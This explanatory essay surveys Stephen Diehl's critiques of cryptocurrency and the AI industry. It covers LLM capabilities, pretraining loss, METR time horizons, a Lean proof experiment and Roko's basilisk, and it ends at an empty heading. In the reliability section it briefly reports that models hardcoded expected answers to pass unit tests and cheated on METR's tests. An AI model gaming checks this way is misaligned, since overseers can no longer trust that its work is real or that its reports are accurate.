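# Stephen Diehl's essays on AI hype, ideology and finance

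## Stephen Diehl's writing, from cryptocurrency to AI

Stephen Diehl is a software engineer and essayist who became known as a critic of cryptocurrency and has written critically about the AI industry since 2024. The AI essays discuss large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Diehl thinks LLMs are useful but limited tools. Diehl also thinks talk of AGI is part performance and part faith, and that it props up a financial bubble, in which asset prices far exceed what their future earnings can justify. Diehl first made much of this argument about crypto, which they judged far more harshly than AI.

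Before crypto, Diehl's readers were mostly programmers. Diehl's best-known technical work is a free guide to Haskell, a programming language with close ties to academic research. Hasnain (2014), in the reading-log entry *What I Wish I Knew When Learning Haskell*, copied a passage saying that the guide grew out of slides for a user-group talk. Hasnain got through version 2.0 in 75 minutes and expected to need about 75 years to understand it. The software index Ecosyste.ms, in *What I Wish I Knew When Learning Haskell*, dates the guide's code repository to March 2014 and lists 2,580 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub use to bookmark projects they like. Diehl stopped work on the guide at version 2.3. In *Sunsetting "What I Wish I Knew"*, Diehl reported hundreds of emails from grateful readers and compared Haskell to nuclear fusion, a technology that could change the world but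 is always 10 to 15 years from widespread use.

*Understanding Crypto 5*, an episode of the Rational Reminder podcast, introduced Diehl, a critic of crypto, as a London-based engineer who works with financial technology. His old blog index lists 36 posts from November 2019 to January 2023, 19 of them from 2021. Nearly all are about crypto. The first is about Libra, the currency that Facebook planned to launch, and later titles include "The Crypto Chernobyl" and "The Tinkerbell Griftopia".

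### The argument against crypto

A cryptocurrency is a digital token, and a blockchain is the ledger that tracks who owns it. Many computers keep copies of the ledger and add to it, and in principle no single party controls it. The fullest short statement of what Diehl has against all this is Diehl's *The Case Against Crypto* (2021). The blog index dates it December 31, 2021, though Diehl now heads it as a summary from 2020, updated for 2025. (The update seems to have been light, since the text still gives crypto 13 years to find a purpose.)

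Diehl first considers whether blockchains are useful. Their selling point is that users don't need to trust a central party. Diehl argues that this benefit disappears once the ledger has to deal with the outside world, and that developers end up rebuilding slower, worse versions of existing institutions. If house deeds were on a blockchain, for instance, evicting somebody would still require a court. Diehl accepts that crypto beats a simpler technology for four uses: crime, ransomware, extralegal gambling and sanctions evasion.

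Diehl argues that the tokens can't work as money either, because money needs a stable value against ordinary goods, which requires an authority that can expand or contract the supply. Bitcoin's fixed supply rules that out and rewards hoarding. Diehl also points to the American Free Banking Era of 1837 to 1863, when hundreds of private banks issued their own notes. The reserves behind the notes were often doubtful, and one bank's dollar might trade for 60 cents of another's. Merchants lost out, while bankers with inside information profited from the price differences.

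That leaves tokens as investments, and here the argument is simple accounting. Suppose buyers of a token have paid in $D$ dollars in total, and exchanges and miners (the operators whose computers maintain the ledger) have kept $F$ in fees. Sellers have then taken out

$$W = D - F,$$

so the investors' combined gain in dollars, $W - D$, is $-F$. A company's shares differ because the business earns money, and dividends can add to what shareholders take out. A token has no business behind it. Every dollar of one holder's profit comes from a later buyer, and after fees the investors as a group lose.

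The accounting is right, but it also holds for gold bars in a vault, which earn nothing either, and people have long bought gold. Diehl needs a further step to get from "negative-sum" to "worthless". He argues that crypto can become useful money only if its price stabilizes, but a stable price offers no prospect of huge returns, so the speculators leave and the price collapses. Diehl calls this the inevitable fate of all cryptocurrencies. This is the weakest step in his argument, because some buyers may be content to hold a moderately volatile asset for decades.

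If payouts depend on new buyers, somebody has to recruit them, and Diehl uses ideology to explain how. Promoters, they argue, exploit the public's political resentment and its faith in technical fixes. Beneath the "phoney populism" and the "cult-like structure of faith", they see an unregistered security, an investment sold to the public without the disclosures that the law requires. They therefore want tokens regulated as securities, ideally as part of reforms on the scale of the New Deal. Diehl had gone further in March 2021, with a post arguing for a blanket ban.

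Diehl's criticism of cryptocurrency left no room for compromise. When people warned against throwing the baby out with the bathwater, he answered in *The Complete Argument Against Crypto* (2022) that "there is no baby."

### The letter to Congress and the book

On June 1, 2022, 26 technologists sent congressional leaders the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022); Silicon Republic's *Tech experts seek to burst crypto bubble with scathing letter* (2022) confirms the date and the number. Besides Diehl, the signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the IBM software engineer Grady Booch, the novelist Cory Doctorow, the early Netscape developer Jamie Zawinski and the crypto critic Molly White. They asked Congress to resist industry pressure for a "regulatory safe haven". Their technical argument was that ledgers that only allow additions had existed since 1980,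 and that blockchains offer no way to reverse fraudulent payments.

The letter is deliberately milder than Diehl's own essays. Diehl's *Countering the Crypto Lobby* (2022) describes weeks of frustrating negotiation over its wording among skeptics, who ranged from those who saw some redeeming qualities in crypto to those who wanted it all to "die in a fire". Diehl also explains why corporate "permissioned" blockchains should stay out of the policy debate. Once a company can edit the ledger, it has an ordinary database with an audit log, and ordinary people don't lose their savings on those.

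Privacy was evidently hard to agree on. In the text with 26 names, the signatories call most public blockchain products a disaster for financial privacy but acknowledge a handful of privacy-focused exceptions. In the version with 1,500 signatories, they say that blockchains cannot have data privacy mechanisms, which is too strong given those exceptions. One of the 1,500 was Julian Schrittwieser, who gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so rejecting crypto didn't commit anyone to rejecting AI.

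In *Congressional Letter Campaign*, Diehl (2022) counted 1,700 signatures on the letter by the close of the campaign. He explained that it contained no specific policy proposals because software engineers aren't necessarily versed in banking regulation and tax law. It was meant to tell Congress that many engineers doubted the lobbyists' claims.

Two weeks after the letter, Diehl published the 308-page book *Popping the Crypto Bubble* (2022) with Jan Akalin and Darren Tseng. Tseng had also signed the letter. According to the summary in Dagens Næringsliv's *Stephen Diehl*, a Financial Times interview, the book traces Bitcoin from the global financial crisis to a post-2016 gold rush that Diehl calls the "Grifter Era". The reviewer in *Book Review* (2023), on the site Of Numbers, had also been labeled a "crypto critic" for years and had wanted to like the book, but ranked it last of the eight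 blockchain books they had formally reviewed, partly for poor editing. Even so, Diehl's public standing was high. Bloomberg's crypto podcast introduced them as a leading skeptic and co-founder of the Center for Emerging Technology Policy.

### The defenders' reply, and what happened next

Human rights campaigners made the most serious reply. CoinQuora's *Human Rights Leaders Seek Responsible Crypto Policy in Open Letter* (2022) reports that 21 people signed their letter, including Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation and Meron Estefanos of the Eritrean Initiative on Refugee Rights. They urged Congress to consider the advantages of bitcoin and of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to match the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

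The disagreement is largely about whose alternatives to crypto count. Diehl argues that stablecoins don't need to exist because "we have banks", with a framework that has worked well for 150 years. That is a good answer for an American with an insured account, but a much worse one for a refugee, or for a dissident whose government can freeze the account. Diehl's own list of exceptions includes evading sanctions, and a tool that gets money past sanctions will also get it past a bad government's controls. These uses don't justify the thousands of speculative tokens, but they do weaken the claim that crypto has no legitimate use.

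Events at first supported Diehl's criticism of cryptocurrency. FTX, a large crypto exchange, collapsed in November 2022. In an interview with Current Affairs that month, *The Entirely Predictable Collapse of FTX Exposes the Failures of Regulators* (2022), Diehl said that most tokens had collapsed over the previous year and that many had turned out to be outright scams. FTX's collapse was strong evidence of fraud and absent supervision but weaker evidence about blockchains, since customers had handed their money to a conventional company that misused it.

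After that, markets and lawmakers moved the other way. US regulators approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin in January 2024, and that December bitcoin's price passed $100,000, more than double its level when Diehl posted *The Case Against Crypto*. In July 2025 the United States adopted a law specifically for stablecoins, three years after Diehl's post "Stablecoins Do Not Deserve Special Treatment". The higher price counts against the forecast of inevitable collapse, at least on any timescale useful to an investor or legislator, but it doesn't refute the accounting, because later buyers can keep arriving for years. The policy fight continued, and in 2026 the 1,500-name letter appeared among testimony to a Maryland legislative committee.

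### What carries over to AI

Diehl explicitly links the two subjects in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, an undated essay not filed with their other AI posts. It opens with a decade of broken promises. Social media was supposed to bring connection and democracy but brought polarization. Cryptocurrencies promised financial liberation and became "speculative bubbles rife with scams". The metaverse is nearly empty, gig work proved precarious, and Theranos and WeWork showed how successful a bad company can become by making bold claims. After all that, Diehl argues, the public was no longer willing to give AI's promoters the benefit of the doubt, and Diehl calls the suspicion they met "entirely deserved".

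Diehl's list convincingly explains why people distrust the AI industry, but it is much weaker evidence about AI itself. He chose the examples because they failed, and someone who started with smartphones and cloud computing could make an optimistic list. Readers can use the track record to decide how closely to examine a new promise, but they still have to examine it.

Diehl also uses religious vocabulary for both crypto and AI. He wrote of crypto's cult-like faith, and *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst* (2025) describes chief executives and venture capitalists as "high priests, delivering sermons" about AGI. He repeats his complaint about speculative money too, calling AI a "speculative gold rush".

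Diehl considers cryptocurrency worthless but sees value in AI. The same 2025 essay opens by calling language models "genuinely useful tools" and describes how Diehl uses them for boilerplate code, tricky logic problems and documentation. Diehl therefore hopes that a crash would free AI from impossible expectations, rather than end it as he hopes a crash would end crypto.

In the backlash essay, Diehl uses this to warn fellow critics that people who say AI has "no uses" are ignoring what others do with it every day. Programmers have taken up coding assistants in large numbers, and academic researchers in the field aren't all deluded. Diehl also observes that AI is good at producing the reports and presentations required by "bullshit jobs", the anthropologist David Graeber's name for work that feels devoid of value. Diehl calls this output human-made "slop", the usual word for low-quality content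 that AI generates in bulk. Citing David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", Diehl separates the question of whether such work should exist from whether AI speeds it up, and concludes that denying the uses outright weakens the rest of the critique. Diehl blames social media for some of the exaggeration, because platforms such as Bluesky and LinkedIn reward the most extreme version of any opinion.

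This is a striking change from 2022, when Diehl dismissed "appeals to moderation" about crypto, but the two positions are probably consistent. Diehl seems to judge both technologies by whether people use them for ordinary work that something simpler wouldn't do better. Diehl had written that, as far as they could tell, nobody used permissioned blockchains for anything, but Diehl used LLMs in their own daily work.

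### The AI essays in order

Diehl's posts on AI are mostly not polemics. Diehl's list of posts with the tag "ai" had 38 entries in August 2026, going back to April 2023, and about 30 of them are technical tutorials or notes. They cover such things as fine-tuning a model, setting up a particular Nvidia machine, and a nine-part series on compiler infrastructure. The essays that matter most for Diehl's wider argument are these:

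- **February 1, 2024:** "Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart"
- **September 14, 2024:** "AGI Discourse as Kayfabe" (kayfabe is the wrestling trade's word for presenting staged events as real)
- **May 2, 2025:** "AI Slopocalypse 2027"
- **June 17, 2025:** "What is AI market actually worth?"
- **July 18, 2025:** "It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst"
- **August 12, 2025:** "The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem"
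- **February 16, 2026:** "Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?", a test of one of Anthropic's models on proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step

Diehl lists two related pieces under a different tag, philosophy. *Silicon Valley's (totally not a cult) Ideologies* (2024) is a satirical guide to the tech industry's schools of thought, and "The Future of Maths May Be Deeply Weird" is from June 2025.

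The Lean post is the most recent entry in the August 2026 list, although Diehl kept publishing book reviews until at least May 20, 2026. It is quite different in tone from the essays before it. In July 2025 Diehl complained of improvements "you can barely notice". Seven months later, in *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?* (2026), they reported that models had become "exponentially better in the last six months" at this kind of proof.

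## What Diehl says language models can and cannot do

Diehl set out their view of the technology in February 2024, in *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*. The title compares LLMs to pocket calculators, which excel at arithmetic without understanding number theory. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An LLM produces text by matching patterns in a huge body of internet text and recombining them.
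2. It has no world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are. Diehl thinks the current architecture can't develop one.
3. Without a world model it can't tell truth from falsehood, so it hallucinates (makes things up with confidence).
4. Knowledge is justified true belief, and an LLM has no machinery for belief and no concept of truth to justify anything against.
5. So LLMs know and understand nothing, and making them bigger won't help. A different architecture might.

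Philosophers have disputed the definition in step 4 since 1963, when Edmund Gettier described justified true beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge. The dispute doesn't weaken Diehl's argument much, because he only needs to assume that knowledge requires belief.

The bigger problem is that the conclusion implies little about performance. A calculator does long division correctly without understanding it. Diehl also mentions computer algebra systems, which do calculus faster than a mathematician without understanding it. If LLMs are like that, they could outperform people at most intellectual work without understanding any of it. To predict that they will fail at something, Diehl has to rely on steps 2 and 3, which are empirical claims about what happens inside a network.

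In 2024 Diehl mostly separated the question of whether LLMs are minds from the question of what they can do, and accepted that they might have "enormous economic value". By July 2025 Diehl was treating the two questions together. In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, Diehl called the models "incredibly sophisticated mimics, not nascent minds" and, in the same passage, said that they can't reason abstractly and that they break down outside their training data.

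### Looking for a world model

Researchers can check for a world model by examining a network's internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they edited that activity to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in LLMs' internal activity that separates true from false statements on simple factual matters. Pushing the activity along that direction made the models treat false statements as true.

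More recently, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activates a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a mechanism behind some hallucinations. The model declines to answer by default, but recognizing a name switches that default off, sometimes even when the model has learned little beyond the name.

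Diehl is wrong that LLMs have a "complete absence" of a world model and that their architecture rules one out. Board positions and state capitals are small parts of the world, though, and nobody has shown that an LLM's model of the rest is complete or consistent. Step 3 also needs revising, because LLMs do carry some information about what is true, but their output doesn't reliably follow it. Better training might reduce this defect.

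### Was progress slowing in 2025?

In the summer of 2025, Diehl argued that progress in language models seemed to be slowing. In *What is AI actually worth?*, they wrote that scaling appeared to be "hitting a wall of diminishing returns". In July they said that the step from GPT-4 to its successors felt like a minor revision. In August, in *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, they saw "mounting evidence that we are late on the S-curve", the stage where growth flattens out.

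About one part of training, Diehl had a point. LLMs first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Developers track it with the pretraining loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each actual piece of text $x_i$ after seeing the pieces before it. Lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. So when Diehl was writing, OpenAI's pretraining really was improving slowly.

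It's less clear that scaling had reached its limit. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that's right, the flat stretch is poor evidence about the limits of scaling, because OpenAI hadn't scaled up pretraining during it.

More importantly, models' abilities kept improving while their pretraining loss barely changed. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability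 scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, before any of Diehl's three posts.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration in several metrics from about the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024, though it warns that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. Eight days after the *Code Monkey* post, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that progress on software tasks that year was maybe 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. The absence of such jumps may explain Diehl's impression, since someone waiting for another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have been disappointed even though the smaller steps were coming faster.

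### Benchmarks and "vibes"

Diehl also wrote that deciding which model is better is "a matter of vibes", except on tasks with binary answers, and that benchmarks mostly exist to supply charts for product launches and investors.

METR doesn't sell models, so its time horizons are a fair test of this complaint. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

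The individual figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Diehl later tested, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

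The trend is more robust than the horizon estimates themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such a trend contradicts Diehl's July 2025 claim that "you can barely notice" the improvements.

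Diehl's exception for binary answers matters, though, because most of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results when METR tried tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

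ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning fairly directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 François Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3, so Diehl's statement in July was a reasonable reading of the evidence. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That same month a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. No training data contained a proof to imitate. "Inability to reason abstractly" is no longer a defensible description of the best models.

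### The category theory test

In February 2026, as an experiment, Diehl rebuilt Kitty Cats, their small library of category theory, with Claude Opus 4.6 in two 30-minute sessions. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the arrows between them. Diehl has kept the library for about ten years and rewrites it whenever a new proof language comes along, moving from Haskell to Agda, Idris, Coq and then Lean. It takes its definitions and theorems from two textbooks and builds everything from scratch in about 900 lines.

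The basic definitions went quickly. Facts such as the associativity of composing arrows in a category, $(f \circ g) \circ h = f \circ (g \circ h)$, took one or two steps to prove. Diehl thought most competent models would have managed them.

The hardest part was a theorem that programmers know as a joke: a monad is a monoid in the category of endofunctors. Lists give the idea. Let $T(a)$ be the type of lists of things of type $a$. There is an operation $\eta$ that puts one item into a list by itself, and an operation $\mu$ that flattens a list of lists into a single list. These make $T$ a monad, provided that they obey some laws, one of which is

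$$\mu_a \circ T(\mu_a) = \mu_a \circ \mu_{T(a)}.$$

A list of lists of lists flattens to the same result whether you start with the inner layers or the outer ones. This looks like the associative law of multiplication, $(xy)z = x(yz)$, and the theorem makes the resemblance exact, with $\mu$ as the multiplication and $\eta$ as the unit. (A monoid is anything with an associative multiplication and a unit.) To prove the theorem in Lean, you first have to show that mappings like $T$ form a category with a suitable product, and then turn equations about each type $a$ into equations about whole transformations.

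Diehl's verdict on whether Opus could write proper code for Lean, a proof assistant, was "yes, kinda mostly". The model got the structure right, and its proofs were correct but close to unreadable. Diehl had it move the repeated steps into named lemmas, which cut the main definition from 22 lines to 7. Diehl was pleasantly surprised that it also proved the Yoneda lemma, a central result in category theory, including a step Diehl called slightly tricky. It did badly at rewrites that required planning several steps ahead. It would apply a lemma in the wrong place or use the wrong command, and giving it more time to reason didn't obviously help. Diehl compared these errors to those of a graduate student in their first semester with a proof assistant.

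This was one informal trial on textbook theorems, with an expert guiding the model. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested models on 100 category theory theorems in Lean, without hints. The best model, Opus 4.6's predecessor Opus 4.5, proved 12% of them within four attempts. It proved 55% of the easy theorems and none of the hard ones. So easier theorems, human guidance and good tools probably contributed a good deal to Diehl's better result, as did the newer model.

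Still, Diehl's February 2026 post contradicts their posts from the previous summer on what the models can do and how fast they are improving. In August 2025 they were still calling LLMs "high-dimensional word calculators". In February they wrote that Opus's mistakes "are not deep failures of understanding" and that the model "knows what it wants to prove". They also left the question of whether it reasons or only approximates reasoning "to the philosophers", though in 2024 they had firmly denied that LLMs reason. Diehl doesn't mention the earlier essays or take anything back, and still thinks humans are decisively better at seeing when a proof is "correct but not yet good".

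### What a proof checker adds

Diehl gave much of the credit to two open-source tools that connected the model to Lean. They let Opus write a step, see what remained to prove, read the error message and try again.

This supplies from outside what step 3 of the 2024 argument said LLMs lack. The model doesn't need to know whether its proof is valid, because Lean rejects every invalid one. Suppose each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one valid proof in $k$ attempts is

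$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 50$, the chance that at least one proof is correct is about 92%. Without a checker, the user would have 50 plausible proofs and no easy way to find the correct ones.

A checker makes a capable model trustworthy, but it can't help if $p$ is zero. Opus 4.5 proved 8.25% of the LeanCat theorems on the first attempt. If every theorem had been equally hard, four attempts should have raised that to about 29%, but the actual figure was 12%, because most of the theorems were beyond the model however often it tried. Feedback helped more than repetition did, and the best score rose to 24% when Xu and colleagues let models search Lean's library and revise their proofs after each error.

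The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted at the time that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians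 could be sure of the result without understanding the proof themselves or settling whether Claude understood it.

### The complaint about reliability

Few jobs have a checker like that. In *What is AI actually worth?*, Diehl wrote that LLMs are "not reliable, consistent, or accurate enough" for most knowledge work, and that no foreseeable breakthrough would make them so. This assessment has held up much better than the claims about scaling.

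The best evidence for it comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the projection gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction from a different index, not a METR measurement, and real assignments are often vague or even impossible, so the true gap may be smaller. But the comparison would have to be wrong by a very large factor to eliminate the gap.

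Diehl had described one cause in August 2025. A model asked to fix a failing unit test (a small automatic check that code gives the expected output) would often hardcode the expected answer, which Diehl compared to a student memorizing the answer key. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that some of the strongest models were still undermining METR's tests by cheating later in 2026. A program can pass a unit test and be useless because the test covers only a few cases, whereas a Lean proof has to cover every case the theorem mentions.

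More software could get that kind of guarantee. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs about real systems, and expects LLMs to make the proofs much cheaper. But somebody still has to state precisely what the program should do, and nobody can do that for a marketing plan or a hiring decision.

Unreliable tools can still be worth using if their mistakes are easy to catch. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that agents do things that would get a person fired immediately, and jokes that the natural response is to start a thousand more of them.

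## Diehl's account of AGI talk as performance and faith

Diehl thinks LLMs are limited, and he has offered two explanations for why the people building them still predict AGI. The first is that the predictions are a show that benefits everyone who takes part. The second is that the people making the predictions belong to something like a religion.

### The wrestling comparison

Diehl, in *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, compares AGI talk to a scripted wrestling match and says that the industry leaders who engage in it "are not sincere". Diehl treats this as common knowledge and gives no evidence about any particular leader. Most of the essay explains how the show keeps going:

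1. Nobody has agreed on what AGI is. A company can change what it's aiming for and still seem to be getting closer, which Diehl calls "conceptual arbitrage".
2. Every group gains from the story. Venture capitalists get deals, the media get an audience, researchers get grants and critics get a platform.
3. The people with the expertise to debunk the story often have careers that depend on it, so they keep quiet. Nobody has to organize this. Diehl compares it to the silence about the emperor's new clothes.
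4. Failures become part of the story. After a missed deadline, the delay turns into "responsible development", and a limitation turns into an opportunity for future research.

Diehl also casts the people in the AI debate as wrestling characters. Founders are the heroes ("faces"), who keep promising that AGI is eighteen months away. AI safety advocates are the villains ("heels"), who warn of existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Diehl thinks the urgency they create serves to justify massive investment in the technology they criticize. Policymakers and the heads of tech platforms are the authority figures, who make speeches about regulation but leave the industry's power intact.

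Diehl takes a second idea, the simulacrum, from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used the word for a representation that no longer depends on any original. Baudrillard compared this to a map that comes before the territory. For Diehl, the AGI story is such a map, because startups and researchers choose projects that fit it, and people then hail each new model as a step toward AGI because the story depends on such steps. That seems plausible. But Diehl also claims that the story has "entirely consumed its referent", so that nobody can tell representation from reality any more. This contradicts the same essay's description of the industry's real research as useful but limited.

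The complaint about definitions has good support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, traces the term AGI to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that followed rules in one narrow field. In OpenAI's later agreement with Microsoft, AGI meant AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

The claim about silent experts is weaker. The AI Now Institute also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These researchers may have been wrong, but they did state their doubts. In the backlash essay, Diehl partly concedes this by accepting that academic researchers aren't all deluded.

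### The religious explanation

In *What is AI actually worth?*, Diehl calls the AI labs "monasteries for a new rationalist cult". Rationalists are a movement around the forum LessWrong, and many of them expect AI to transform the world and fear its risks. Diehl says they recognize one another by their talk of Bayesian priors (how likely you think something is before you see new evidence) and expected utility (the value of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). He also says they await a "Machine God" by 2027 and don't notice that their own impulse is religious.

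In the backlash essay, Diehl also objects to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because it can rank hypothetical future people or digital minds above people alive today. Diehl writes that some in the industry want artificial successors to replace humanity. Diehl also sees strong libertarian and anti-democratic leanings among tech leaders, some of whom seem to picture themselves as Nietzschean supermen or Ayn Rand heroes. Diehl likens promises to cure all diseases or build a god to "messianic prophecies".

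This is a fair explanation of why the public finds the industry alarming, which is the subject of the backlash essay. It's less convincing as a description of one movement. People who want AI to replace humanity oppose those who fear it will, and libertarians who want no regulation oppose safety researchers who want an international treaty. Diehl says that Silicon Valley isn't monolithic, but he names hardly anyone in the essay, so it's hard to tell who holds which view.

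Performance and faith can't both be true of the same person at the same moment, because a performer knows that the fight is fixed and a believer doesn't. Diehl's best answer is the "spectrum of belief" described near the end of the kayfabe essay. Some participants take everything literally, like die-hard fans, while others play along cynically and show insiders that they're in on it. In the market essay, Diehl similarly describes the movement as equal parts tax optimization, career-minded signaling and true belief.

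The spectrum makes the two accounts compatible, but it undermines the opening claim that industry leaders are insincere, because Diehl gives no way to tell which leaders are sincere. Diehl may not need that claim. Suppose investors prefer founders who are confident that AGI is near. Founders who believe this would then raise more money and hire people who agree with them, while doubters would find work elsewhere. After a few years the industry would be full of sincere believers, without anyone having lied. This explanation is better than the wrestling theory, and Diehl comes close to it when they call the system "less a conscious deception and more a self-reinforcing framework".

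### The "intellectual backbone"

The market essay's main evidence for the religious account is a long quotation with no author or source. The quoted writer speculates that a future AI might create "a living hell" for many of the people who now work to reduce existential risk, because they gave too little. Diehl calls this "the intellectual backbone of the movement".

The passage appears to come from a July 2010 post by a LessWrong user called Roko. *Roko's basilisk*, a page on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, quotes a sentence from that post about "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", and Diehl's quotation contains the same sentence word for word.

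Roko's argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the page's example, they get \$10 each if both cooperate and \$1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so under the standard theory, a player should defect. This holds even against an exact copy of yourself, though the copy will do whatever you do and you would both be better off cooperating. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, in which players can take account of such links between their choices.

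Roko noticed that the link might also hold across time. If you can predict that a future AI would punish people who knew about it and didn't help, you have a reason to help now. So an AI that reasons this way might have a reason to carry out the punishment. Roko thought this could apply even to the kind of benevolent AI Yudkowsky hoped for, which would pursue humanity's considered wishes.

Commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument, objecting that once the AI exists, punishing people for the past uses up resources and gains nothing. Yudkowsky also thought Roko's scenario was wrong, but he feared that some variant might be dangerous. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. According to the Alignment Forum page, the ban convinced outsiders that LessWrong's users believed the argument.

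Roko wasn't trying to win converts either. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the door of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko sided with the mob. Diehl's own quotation also implies that the argument would be a poor way to recruit anyone, since by its reasoning a person who dismisses existential risk as "nonsense" has almost nothing to fear, and the people at risk are those who take it seriously.

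Both of these accounts come from the community, which has an interest in playing the episode down. Roko did report that one person at the institute had nightmares about the idea, and the ban was strange enough to invite religious comparisons. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a scholarly article, treats such thought experiments as "implicit religion". But the community rejected the post and its founder deleted it, so it isn't the community's intellectual backbone. The community's central worry is that nobody knows how to give safe goals to an AI that is smarter than people, or how to check that it has them. Diehl doesn't discuss that problem in the market essay.

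### The parody of *AI 2027*

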